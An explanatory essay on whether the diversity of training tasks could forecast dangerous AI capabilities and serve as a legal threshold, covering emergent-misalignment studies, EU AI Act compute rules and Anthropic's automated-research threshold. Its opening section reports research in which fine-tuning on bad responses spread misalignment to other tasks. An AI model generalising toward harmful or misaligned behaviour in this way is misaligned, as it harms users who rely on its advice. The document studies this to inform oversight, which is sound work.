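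Training on a single kind of task can be enough to spread misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned each model on bad responses from one cell and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread widely, usually most strongly to prompts that shared the training task. The subject made less difference. Askin and colleagues also found, with artificial tasks, that misalignment spread more broadly from tasks the model had already learned well.

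Other features of the training also change the result:

- **Format.** *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the training prompts, with the same content, changed the amount of misalignment.
- **Individual examples.** *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes.
- **How well the model learns the data.** Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell.
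- **Model size.** The evidence conflicts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and its severity rose with model size. Askin and colleagues, however, cite studies in which it appeared consistently across model families and sizes.

Counting only the harmful tasks wouldn't solve the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standards of evidence in this field, describes a model fine-tuned on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers to test questions, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, a rate similar to some results from deliberately harmful data. Conversely, insecure code doesn't always cause misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues saw no such effect when the training data presented the code as educational.

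Task diversity could therefore, at most, warn evaluators about a model's abilities. They would need other methods to judge whether the model is inclined to do harm.

### False alarms and missed cases

A total count of tasks would cause false alarms whenever most of the tasks had little to do with the dangerous ability. Zhuo and colleagues found that a 32-billion-weight model trained to repair software solved an average of 12.7% of hacking challenges, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size. On *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, none of three other models specialised in software repair scored above 2%. These models are well behind today's best, but they show that extensive training in a related field does not necessarily make a model good at hacking.

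Even a fairly accurate measure would raise many false alarms if dangerous abilities were rare. Suppose 10 of 100 new models will soon develop one, and the measure flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would flag 8 models correctly and 18 wrongly, so 18 of its 26 alarms would be false. That error rate might be acceptable if an alarm only led to closer testing, but it would make the measure a poor basis for stopping a project.

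Missed cases are more worrying. A specialised model trained only on biological sequences might have low task diversity and still be dangerous. An ability can also improve after training ends. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that hacking agents solved significantly more challenges when they had more attempts and more rounds of interaction, although the gains gradually shrank. These improvements would not have changed any measure of the training tasks or the amount of training compute.

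### Relabelling tasks to stay below a limit

If a law set a limit of 100,000 tasks, a developer could combine every ten related tasks under one label and report a tenth as many, without changing the training data or the model. If the number of tasks tripled every year, this relabelling would hide about two years of growth. A developer could also split the tasks among several rounds of training and report each round separately.

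A similarity-based measure such as the Vendi score would be harder to evade this way. But if developers chose the similarity function, they could pick one that made different tasks look alike, so the regulator would have to fix the function in advance.

Actually removing tasks would probably make the model less useful, so a developer would have a reason not to do it. A developer could evade a limit more easily by changing only the records.

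### What the law uses now

European law relies mainly on compute. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). A developer can't avoid this threshold by dividing training into stages, because it applies to cumulative compute. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and included later fine-tuning in the total.

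Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes this necessary. A diversity measure could in principle be added this way. The explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality" and of the associated capabilities and risk. No published measure of task diversity has yet met that standard for large models.

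The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The first criteria, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of weights, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The rest, listed on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page, are test results, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. A model presumably has high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

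Two of these criteria, data set size and test results, come close to task diversity. The size of a data set, which the Annex suggests measuring in tokens, can grow without any new tasks. Test results include the number of tasks a model can do without further training and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". A diversity measure would try to predict that ability, but evaluators can measure it only once the model exists. The AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers the models behind AI agents.

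Developers can't lower their measured compute by relabelling tasks, which is an advantage when setting a legal limit, though any fixed limit goes out of date as training methods improve.

### Company frameworks and Anthropic's announcement

Companies' safety frameworks focus more directly on what models can do. Besides weapons, Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage or automate research. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it relies on broader analysis and arguments about safety.

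Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because a forecast can trigger it. The threshold is met if models replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met should Anthropic "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. That would mean two years of normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithms together normally produced a ninefold gain each year, they would instead produce an 81-fold gain.

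On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not rely on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

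Observed progress was already hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted report and calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times the normal rate. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

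In its filing, Anthropic also said that it had noticed a significant earlier acceleration only after it happened. Much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, such as benchmark results, which appear only after the research that produced them. A diversity measure would be a leading indicator, since it describes the training data for models that don't exist yet. The announcement shows that a company will act on expectations, as it would have to do with such a measure.

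It also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name any future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. Some of the forecasts that METR saw remain confidential. A forecast based on task diversity would be no easier to check if the company kept secret the number of tasks, the estimated threshold and the growth rate.

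### What a regulator would need to know

Current disclosure rules would not supply enough information to measure the diversity of training tasks. According to *EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The guide lists no duty to report the number, frequency or similarity of training tasks.

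To calculate a diversity measure, a regulator would need a fixed definition of a task and a standard way to compare two tasks. It would also need a record of the tasks used in every stage of training, including those that a program generated. The record would have to show how often the model trained on each task, because a pool of billions of tasks may include many that the model never tried. To turn the measure into a forecast, the regulator would also need the model's size, the length of training, and results from smaller models trained at several levels of diversity.

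Calculating a Vendi score could take a lot of computation because it compares every pair of tasks, which means about 5 billion comparisons for 100,000 tasks. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would need only about 50 million. But the score can't exceed the number of tasks in the sample, so this sample couldn't show whether the full set had passed a threshold of 50,000. The regulator would have to use larger samples or set the threshold for samples of a fixed size.

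Developers would probably resist publishing a full list of tasks because it could help their competitors. They could instead run the regulator's program on their own data and report the score, while an independent auditor compared a random sample of tasks with the training records. METR's review is a partial precedent, since Anthropic let METR examine evidence that the company withheld from the public. An auditor of training tasks would need broader access, because an auditor who checked only the tasks a developer chose to report would not find any it had left out.
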